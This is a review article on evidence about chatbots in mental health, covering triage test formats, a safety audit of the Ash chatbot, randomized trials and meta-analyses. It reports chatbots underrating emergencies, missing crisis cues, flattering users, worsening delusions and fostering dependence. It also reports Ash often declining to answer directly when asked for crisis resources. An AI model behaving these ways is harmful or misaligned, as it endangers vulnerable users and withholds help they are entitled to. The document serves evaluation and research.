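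Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real use to be no better, because people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the measured error came from the test itself. Its instructions made the chatbot pick a letter, rely only on the information in the message and answer without asking questions, which people don't usually ask of a chatbot.

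The first version of their reply, in March, supported this argument with five other models and 17 new scenarios. When patients' messages sounded natural and the models could answer freely, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer, but in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats.

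The researchers then ran the original 60 cases through six models, and the advantage of natural conversation disappeared.

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without exam instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
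| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now looked more dangerous than a forced letter. Much of this difference came from the scoring, because two automated judges had to turn each written answer into a letter. For the symptom-only diabetes case, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The judges scored this as C because they were told to score only the main recommendation, not its conditions. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made further action depend on something the patient could check or report.

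Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation generally restores the models' performance. They now claim only that the format can greatly raise or lower the measured error rate. They want a test in which the models can ask questions and receive answers that researchers have written in advance, which would allow a real exchange without relying on a simulated patient.

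The reply weakens the 52% figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers tested models from several companies but not that product. A physician on their team doubted that the asthma cases needed the emergency department. But ChatGPT Health also chose too low a level of care in 5 of 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, which always needs emergency care.

The dispute also does not affect the result that matters most for mental health. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without normal medical findings such as blood results. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to a crisis line, but it appeared in only four of the 14 cases. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with them.

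Few people would attach blood results to a message like that, so this failure may be rare in practice. But only four cases triggered a banner, so at least three of the seven scenarios without test results never did, and the test results can't explain every missing banner. The researchers counted only banners, and a reply without one could still urge the person to get professional help.

Other tests make the task easier than real life. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required every message to contain all the clinical facts needed to judge its urgency, so it didn't test whether a chatbot would notice missing information and ask about it. Even with complete messages, the chatbots rated 23 emergencies too low, and expressed high confidence each time.

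### What 20,000 real conversations contained

A company with users can read their real conversations instead of simulating them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built specifically for mental health. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

Ash has two layers of protection for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and a user gets no crisis help only if both fail. The first is the chatbot, which its developers trained to recognize risk and offer crisis resources. The second is a separate classifier that reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. A fast model in the classifier flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model checks the flags. If the slower model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with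 crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

In practice, one safety layer can catch what another misses. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for things like self-harm scars and colors for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot decoded it and gave crisis resources. Someone writing a scenario-based test would be unlikely to think of such a case.

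To look for failures, the researchers ran an automated judge four times on each conversation. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag out of four was enough to trigger a review. That produced too many false alarms, so in December the researchers required three flags.

| Number of conversations | September 2025 | December 2025 |
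|---|---|---|
| Sampled at random | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving suicide or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis help from either layer | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" just as the conversation ended. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. This user reported in feedback that the urge to cut had gone away after the conversation.

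Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations to get a rate of 0.38%. But psychologists found no suicide or self-harm in 264 of the 800, so those conversations shouldn't count. If the classifier was right about all 456 conversations it caught, which the psychologists didn't review, the rate was 3 out of 536, or 0.6%. Counting only the 80 cases the psychologists confirmed gives 3.75%, which is probably too high because the classifier had already missed these cases. Any of these rates would be low, and the chatbot's success with 77 of those 80 is a good result for the two-layer design.

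The researchers also ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four existing tests. Every model scored close to 100% on two of them, so those scores don't help distinguish safer models from riskier ones. One of the two used plainly dangerous requests, and the other used attempts to persuade a model to ignore its limits. On a third test, Ash gave harmful answers to 6% of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, while the other models did so for 17% to 52%.

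These tests used Ash's model without the classifier or the banner, so they didn't test the product that people use. The results also suggest that caution can make a model less helpful. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate of direct answers could reflect either good judgment or indiscriminate avoidance.

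### What no failures in 600 conversations can prove

The audit could find only failures that the automated judge had flagged. As a check, clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the verdicts of the judge or the classifier. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six.

Finding no failures doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of this is

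p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 600 conversations, it gives an upper limit of 0.5%.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because only 1% of the 600 conversations involved any risk. If Ash had failed every one of those users, the overall failure rate would still have been only 1%. Someone with suicidal thoughts needs to know how often Ash fails people like them, and only six of the conversations help answer that. With a sample of six, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39%, or 46% with the more cautious two-sided interval, which uses 0.025 in place of 0.05. So the random sample alone can't rule out that Ash fails almost half of the people at risk.

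The larger audit makes a rate that high very unlikely, but its result depends on how well the judge detects at-risk conversations. The judge flagged all six in the sample, but by the same calculation it could be missing up to 46% of them. Stamatis and colleagues allow for this by raising their estimate from 3 failures to as many as 5.5 in the 20,000 conversations. This assumes that Ash does equally well in the conversations the judge misses. Ash may also miss hints that are too faint for the judge to detect, so there could be more than 5.5 failures.

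To show directly that Ash fails fewer than 1% of people at risk, clinicians would have to review about 300 at-risk conversations and find no failures. If one conversation in 100 involves risk, they would have to read about 30,000 chosen at random to find that many. They could save time by reading only the conversations that software flagged, but they would again miss whatever the software missed.

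The audit has other gaps that a bigger sample wouldn't fill. It covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from those who refused. It was also limited to suicide and self-harm, so it can't show how Ash responds to someone with delusions, mania or an eating disorder.

### After the conversation ends

Researchers in the Oxford trial had both the conversations and the participants' decisions, so the trial shows how much a transcript can leave out. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that chatbots often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but the person had dropped the idea by the end. A relevant condition appeared in 65.7% of the GPT-4o transcripts, nearly twice the share of participants who named one in their answer.

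The Ash audit has transcripts but no record of what users did afterwards. It counts a conversation as handled if a crisis number appeared, whether the user then called it, ignored it or felt brushed off and deleted the app. It counts the conversation with the user whose urge to self-harm went away as a failure, and the researchers know about the improvement only because that user chose to leave feedback. Transcripts also can't show what happened to anyone else in the house. If a mother asks a chatbot how to talk to her son about his cutting, an auditor can judge the advice but can't tell whether she followed it or how he reacted.

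## Do people who use these tools feel better, and does it last?

The Ash audit follows users only to the end of each conversation. To learn whether anyone felt better afterwards, researchers have to contact the same people again and compare them with people who did something else. In trials with the general public, personal advice from a chatbot has made little lasting difference to well-being. Results are better in trials of therapy chatbots for people with symptoms, with some relief from depression over a few weeks, but most of these trials collect no data after treatment ends.

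### People followed the advice but felt no better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested everyday advice in a study of 2,302 British adults, recruited in July 2025. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, but the researchers randomly assigned about one in nine to discuss a hobby or interest instead. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

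Among those who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because GPT-4o offers suggestions even in a chat about gardening. Both figures are self-reported. Someone who went to bed early twice may count that as following advice to sleep more, and some participants may have wanted to seem cooperative.

People did not seem to be more careful when more was at stake. An automated judge rated how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the chatbot's advice. But the trial is weak evidence about the gravest decisions, because so few people received advice at the top of the stakes scale that the researchers left seven of them off their graph. In an exploratory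 analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and other topics into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points in the hobby group's favor (95% interval from 0.07 in the hobby group's favor to 0.04 in the advice group's favor). So if personal advice had any advantage over a chat about hobbies, it was tiny.

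People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, so the content of the advice may not be the reason. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better three weeks later.

Advice can be worth having even if it doesn't make anyone happier. A man who finally gets a mole checked may feel no better three weeks later, but he has still done something useful. The trial didn't measure such benefits. It also had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

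### What the filter kept out of the trial

A small language model checked each of GPT-4o's replies for harm before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a new reply if the first was flagged. The researchers trained this filter on thousands of pieces of advice that clinicians, career coaches and family counselors had graded for harm before the trial. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

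Some versions of the chatbot had instructions that emphasized safety, but these did not significantly lower the rate of harmful advice. Such instructions may still help. Only 22 people were affected across all the versions, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and in SAFE-Teen, instructions about teenage users reduced failures substantially.

The filter was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial can't show what happens when people act on harmful advice. In a million similar conversations without a filter, about 9,600 people would see a potentially harmful reply. If they followed it as often as participants followed ordinary advice, about 7,000 would act on it. People might well be warier of bad advice, but it would be unethical to run a trial to find out.

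The 0.09% figure also leaves out any harmful replies that the filter missed. In testing, the filter correctly separated safe from harmful advice 96% of the time, but the researchers had removed examples on which the professionals disagreed. The professionals disagreed often, with agreement ranging from 0.11 to 0.35 across fields on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filter is therefore probably less accurate on borderline advice, such as whether to confront a difficult mother-in-law.

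Each person in the trial also had only one conversation, so the trial can't show whether people come to depend on a chatbot, or whether its replies get worse over a long exchange, as they did in SIM-VAIL. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single session with the general public partly for ethical reasons, and most participants brought fairly mild problems. The result is reassuring about a single brief conversation with a filtered chatbot, but it doesn't apply to nightly use of an unfiltered one.

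### A month of daily conversations

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, while others debated government policy.

The researchers also varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing an interest in the user's life. They did this with a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that corresponds to a trait in the model's internal activity. As the model writes, the software adds a multiple of this list to its internal state:

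h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal internal state, v is the vector for friend-like behavior, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot was at its friendliest, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Users can't easily talk the model out of a manner set this way, which is an advantage over written instructions.

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points. Friendlier versions also put people in a slightly better mood straight after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Loneliness and social connection did not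 improve significantly either.

People who spent the month discussing emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional conversations may not have done harm. Kirk's team also studied a separate group who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. The emotional group did about as well as this group, and the policy group did better. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit that other topics could have given them. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

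Meanwhile, people became more attached to the chatbot. Their sadness at the end of a conversation increased over the four weeks, mostly in the last one, when they were about to lose access. Sadness was about six points higher among people who used the friendlier versions, and they were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and the participants were drawn from the general public, not from people who had sought out a companion.

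These results also show a problem with training chatbots on people's approval. Companies usually collect preferences after single conversations, when a friendly chatbot is most appealing. The first-day preferences of Kirk and colleagues' participants would have been a misleading guide to what they liked by the fourth week.

The five-day trial of personalized models by Akbulut and colleagues did not measure well-being, but it did measure how comfortable participants were asking for advice. After discussing relationships with a chatbot during the trial, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen among those whose chatbot had no personal information and those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions, but it did not fall in the same way among those whose chatbot used their answers to a questionnaire.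 The researchers suggest that this last version seemed more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else during the week may have caused the decline.

### Therabot's results

Most people in the general public are well to begin with, so their scores have little room to improve. Clinical trials recruit people with symptoms, which gives a treatment a better chance to show an effect.

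Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit Therabot's 210 participants, who all had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than the waitlist group on all three. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of an eating disorder.

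These percentages describe only the people who used Therabot, but the waitlist group improved too. On the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, Therabot users with depression improved by 6.13 points in four weeks, while those on the waitlist improved by 2.63. The difference of 3.5 points is the better measure of Therabot's effect. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with all 6.13 points, even though people without it improved by more than 40% as much.

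The difference was still there a month later, at eight weeks, when Therabot users had improved by 7.93 points and the waitlist group by 4.22. The daily reminders stopped after four weeks, but people could still use the app, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit would last without it.

Dartmouth also reports that participants trusted Therabot and communicated with it about as well as people do with a mental-health professional. But no participant was assigned to a human therapist, so the trial didn't compare the two directly.

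### How large is the effect?

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common scale called an effect size:

d = (improvement in the treated group − improvement in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If it is 6 points and treated people improve by 3 points more than the others, the effect size is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Therabot's effect size for depression was between 0.8 and 0.9 at four weeks and about 0.9 at eight weeks.

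An effect size can also be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated person. That chance is 50% when there is no effect, about 58% for an effect size of 0.3, and about 74% for 0.9. So even when the average effect is large, many treated people do no better than someone who got no treatment.

### Why a waitlist makes a treatment look better

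A waitlist removes natural recovery from the result, since it happens in both groups, but it leaves other differences between them:

difference between groups = effect of the therapy + effect of attention and hope + effect of being told to wait

Suppose Maya and Owen both have depression and join a trial. Maya gets a chatbot app that asks her every day how she is. She knows the researchers hope it will help, so she may look for signs of progress when she fills in the final questionnaire. Owen learns that he must wait two months for the same app. He may be disappointed, or put off seeing his doctor because he expects help soon. Maya could then score better than Owen even if nothing the chatbot wrote was useful.

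In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 randomized trials in adolescents and young adults. Chatbots significantly reduced distress overall, but not when the comparison group was active. People in an active comparison group do something else, such as reading a self-help book or continuing with usual care, so they get much of the same attention and hope as the chatbot users. The effect was larger when the comparison group received only information or nothing.

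The evidence on this point isn't entirely consistent. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between trials with active and passive comparison groups, but with only 14 trials it could have missed a real difference.

Waitlists are also defensible, because someone who can't afford therapy may have no alternative to a chatbot. Hope and daily attention benefit that person even if a simpler app would also provide them. A waitlist trial can help answer whether a chatbot is better than nothing, but it can't show that the therapy caused any improvement, and it may count Owen's disappointment as a benefit of the chatbot.

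### What the pooled trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. One of the broadest is *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (2026), by Sohn, Ha and colleagues. They searched for trials from January 2017 to October 2025 and found 39, with 7,401 people in the depression analysis and 7,621 in the anxiety analysis. The average benefits were small, and many of the trials had a high risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort the result, such as losing many participants or reporting only the most favorable outcomes.

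Other meta-analyses have found benefits of various sizes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* covers research up to May 2023. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 overview of earlier reviews, summarizes a review of 32 studies up to May 2022. In the table, a positive number means people with a chatbot improved more.

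| Meta-analysis | Trials | Effect on depression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 32 studies, in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | Chatbots of all kinds | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) |
| *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* | AI-based chatbots | 0.64 (0.17 to 1.12) |
| Feng and colleagues | Young people, mostly scripted chatbots | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
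| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbots that generate text | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) |

All four reviews point to a benefit that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the reviews overlap, so they aren't independent confirmations, and the older ones mostly cover products that worked differently from today's. Only three of the 31 trials in Feng and colleagues' review tested chatbots that generate their own text. For those chatbots, the estimated effect on depression was potentially large but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

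Zhang and colleagues' review is the most relevant to language models. Across all the forms of distress they analyzed, the average effect was 0.30 (95% interval for the average: 0.004 to 0.59). They also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new, similar trial. It ran from −0.85 to 1.67, so a new chatbot could help people a great deal, have no effect or make them considerably worse.

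The range is wide partly because the trials tested very different things. Some treated people with depression, while others tested whether ChatGPT could calm patients before knee surgery or whether a chatbot made Chinese students less anxious about speaking English. The average of such trials isn't a good estimate for any one of them. None of the 14 had a low risk of bias, and five had a high risk. Trials with positive results also seemed more likely to be published, although adjusting for this did not lower the estimate.

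*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis of ten trials, found a small improvement in depression and no significant improvement in anxiety. It also describes a problem with almost every trial of this kind. Participants usually rate their own symptoms, and they almost certainly know whether they are using a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can take a dummy pill without knowing it.

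### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

If the therapy itself matters, a purpose-built tool should do better than a general-purpose chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested this in 147 adults over three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that helps users define a problem and find a small step toward solving it. Another had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third filled in questionnaires and agreed not to use a chatbot for psychological help.

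| Compared with questionnaires only | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extra improvement on the PHQ-9 | 2.67 points | 2.47 points |
| Effect size, PHQ-9 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Effect size, second depression scale | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Effect size, anxiety | 0.37 (not significant) | 0.27 (not significant) |
| Effect size, well-being | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) |

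Both chatbots did better than questionnaires alone on one measure of depression, and neither clearly beat the other. The improvements were smaller than 3.3 points on the PHQ-9, which the researchers give as the smallest change that usually matters to patients.

The trial was too imprecise to establish whether ChatGPT is as good as a therapy app. The 95% interval for the difference between ChatGPT and ChatMind on the PHQ-9 ran from 0.46 in ChatMind's favor to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so either could be moderately better. The questionnaire group also resembled a waitlist, because everyone in the trial had been promised access to ChatMind at the end. Some of the benefit of both chatbots may therefore have come from attention and hope.

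Missing data make the result even less certain. According to the paper's text, 28 of the 44 people in the ChatMind group completed the final survey, but according to its participant table, 29 of the 44 dropped out, perhaps because the table uses a stricter definition of completion. People who already liked AI were more likely to complete the survey, which could have made both chatbots look better.

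Another way to isolate the effect of a language model is to compare two versions of the same product. *Safety and User Experience* describes a trial in which 160 adults used either the scripted Woebot or a version with some generated text, without knowing which they had. This design makes people's hope of improvement and the attention they receive almost equal in the two groups. But the trial lasted only two weeks, and the researchers did not follow anyone afterwards.

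### How long does any benefit last?

Therapy is supposed to teach people something they can still use after it ends. To test whether a chatbot does this, researchers have to take it away and measure the same people months later, but few have. In Zhang and colleagues' review, 37 of the 44 results had no follow-up assessment.

| Research | Time using the chatbot | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute session | 2 to 3 weeks later |
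| Kuta and colleagues | 3 weeks | At the end |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | At the end |
| Heinz and colleagues | 4 weeks with reminders, then optional | 8 weeks after the start |
| Trials reviewed by Feng and colleagues | Minutes to 4 months | Up to 6 months, in trials with follow-up |

The longest follow-ups come mainly from studies of older chatbots. About half of the trials in Feng and colleagues' review included a follow-up, two weeks to six months later. In the review of 32 studies up to 2022, one study lasted between three months and a year. Most of these chatbots used scripts, so their results can't show how long the benefits of a language model last.

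No 2026 trial described here gave people a language-model chatbot for several months and compared them with a group that didn't have one. The chatbot trial in Peru followed families for about two years, but human experts had written its content, and the mothers' mental health did not change significantly. The longest treatment in Zhang and colleagues' review lasted three months, in a study of 244 patients in England. Some of them used a tool called Limbic Care between therapy sessions, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who used it.

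Slingshot AI has published a longer study of its own mental-health chatbot. Hull and colleagues (2025) studied 305 adults who used it between May and September 2025 and answered questionnaires about their symptoms and social lives. Unlike most trials, the study followed real users in ordinary life. But it had no comparison group, which matters because people with depression on the Therabot trial's waitlist improved by more than four points in eight weeks without a chatbot.

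People also stop using these tools. More than half of the trials in Feng and colleagues' review lost over 20% of their chatbot group. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, even with reminders twice a week. Users in the reviewed trials often complained that the older chatbots were repetitive and couldn't handle unexpected answers. Language models may do better on both counts, but the Kirk trial suggests their appeal can fade too.

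### Who got worse, and who was never in the trial

An adverse event is any worsening or harm during a study, whether or not the tool caused it. Trials that wait for participants to report problems can easily miss them. Kuta and colleagues received no reports of adverse events, but more than a third of their participants did not complete the final survey, and people who feel worse may be among the first to leave.

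Luettgau and colleagues checked everyone who came back for signs of worsening, using two short screening questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety. They counted people whose scores rose clearly or crossed the threshold for a possible disorder. About 6% to 8% got worse, and the rates were similar in every group, including the one that had talked about hobbies, which suggests that the advice did not cause all of these cases. But everyone in the trial had used a chatbot, so the similar rates don't show that chatbots are harmless. Trials of this size would also rarely detect an uncommon harm.

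Trials often leave out the people at greatest risk. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, to avoid distressing them. Only six of the 26 studies in Zhang and colleagues' wider review recruited patients, and some of those were surgical patients. These restrictions are often ethically necessary, but a good result may not apply to people like the simulated users with psychosis and mania who got the worst replies in SIM-VAIL. Such people can still download an app once it is on sale.

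*Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study run with the counseling service of a Swiss university. Counselors did not offer the app to students they considered at high risk, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored above 20 on the PHQ-9 or reported any thoughts of self-harm. Of the 100 students offered the app, 47 accepted, 42 completed the first survey and 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyze. Only six completed the follow-up survey. The researchers had not collected email addresses, to protect the students' privacy, so they could not ask the others how they were.

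## What harm has been recorded in real use, and how common is it?

Researchers usually keep people at high risk out of trials, so most of what we know about serious harm comes from patients' records, lawsuits, company statistics and surveys. This evidence makes it likely that chatbots have made some vulnerable people worse. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it can rarely show that the chatbot was the cause.

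| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical records and case reports | A patient got worse while using a chatbot | How many others did, or whether the patient would have got worse anyway |
| Court filings | What the plaintiffs say the chatbot wrote | Whether the allegations are true, until a court tests them |
| Company data | How many users show signs of distress | Whether the chatbot caused the distress, relieved it or did neither |
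| Surveys | How many users report bad experiences or dependence | Which came first, the chatbot use or the problem |
| Reviews | Which harms researchers have proposed or studied | How common a harm is, if nobody has measured it |

### Twenty-two types of harm

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest overview, covering 119 relevant papers. Its list of 22 types of harm comes from the 32 conceptual papers, which discussed possible harms without collecting new data. The types fall into five groups, and some belong to more than one.

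| Group | Example | Conceptual papers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct psychiatric or psychological harm | A chatbot reinforces delusions or suicidal thoughts | 9 |
| Behavioral or relational harm | A user becomes emotionally dependent and withdraws from other people | 9 |
| Cognitive or educational harm | A user relies on the chatbot to think and loses practice | 7 |
| Safety failures in replies | The chatbot gives false medical information | 12 |
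| Governance, privacy and structural risks | A company fails to protect what users reveal about their health | 13 |

The last column counts papers that raise a concern, not people harmed. Privacy ranks first because many papers raise it. Diel and colleagues say it is still unclear how common these harms are and how they affect users.

The other 87 papers cover narrower subjects, with the least evidence on some of the worst harms. Of the seven papers on psychosis, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Of the 29 on using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 were scenario-based tests and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. One survey suggested that regular users seldom come across harmful content. The best-supported harm was a milder one found in a few experiments, where people who had let a chatbot do a thinking task did worse on later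 tasks.

The 36 papers on dependence mostly report correlations, but two studies offer some evidence about cause and effect. One followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomized trial with 981 people, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Both results suggest that much of the link comes from people who were already struggling.

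Another questionnaire study classed 76% of 1,000 users as mildly to moderately dependent. Diel and colleagues warn that nobody has properly validated such questionnaires against clinical assessments. Some questionnaires also mix emotional dependence with ordinary reliance on a useful tool, so an accountant who uses ChatGPT all day could score highly without feeling attached to it.

The reviewers excluded papers about benefits, and they caution against reading their list as evidence that chatbots do more harm than good. They also did not grade the quality of the studies.

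### What clinicians have seen

Clinical records are more direct evidence of harm because a professional has examined the patient. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) describes a study in which researchers screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients for cases where chatbot use appeared to have had negative effects. They mainly found worsened delusions, along with possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

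Such records can show that the problem exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. A psychiatrist will write about a chatbot only if the patient mentions it or someone thinks to ask, so a search of the notes could miss many cases. The notes may also leave the order of events unclear. If a man spent every night talking to ChatGPT in the month before he went into hospital, the conversations may have fed his delusions, or the illness may have kept him awake and looking for explanations. Diel and colleagues note that people in the early stages of a first psychosis often use search engines to look up their strange perceptions, and many may now ask a chatbot instead.

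*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites reports of reinforced delusions and unsafe health decisions. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a pattern that worries many clinicians, in which a minority of users drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. This drift resembles the decline over long conversations in SIM-VAIL, though real users' conversations can last far longer than ten turns.

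News reports are weaker evidence because journalists look for striking cases and usually can't check a medical history. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harms, including psychosis and suicide, and concluded that only systematic research and formal safety monitoring can show whether the reports match a real clinical risk. An analysis by Frances and Ramos linked 27 chatbots to reports of harm, counting each chatbot once however many complaints there were about it. Futurism points out that the analysis didn't give the number of reports, and the list includes older scripted chatbots such as Woebot.

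### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which used software to look for signs of three problems in a week of ChatGPT use. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, as the Australian Psychological Society did when it converted OpenAI's percentages.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
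|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so we can't add them together. We also can't multiply a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

OpenAI also cautions that these conversations are so rare that small detection errors can change the estimates considerably. For example, if 1,000 of a million users had written about suicidal plans, a detector might find 900 of them and wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the other users, which adds 999 people. The company would then report 1,899 users, almost twice the true number, and more than half of them would be false alarms. The estimates can also be too low. The 0.15% figure for suicidal planning covers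 only explicit signs, so it would miss someone who only hinted.

Even a perfect detector would measure distress among users, not harm from the product. A woman who tells ChatGPT that she has planned her death counts toward the 0.15% whether it persuades her to call her sister, makes her feel worse or has no effect. She also counts if she had felt suicidal for years before ChatGPT existed. A telephone helpline would have a far higher share of callers in distress, but that wouldn't show that the helpline was making them ill. The figure for emotional attachment is a little closer to a measure of harm because the attachment is to the product, but it doesn't show whether users' lives got worse.

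To estimate harm, we would need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly and what happened next. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced the share of replies falling short of its standards by 65–80%, but it didn't give the share for ordinary conversations before or after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The company published scores on deliberately difficult tests, where the updated model met its standards in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It says error rates on these tests don't represent normal use.

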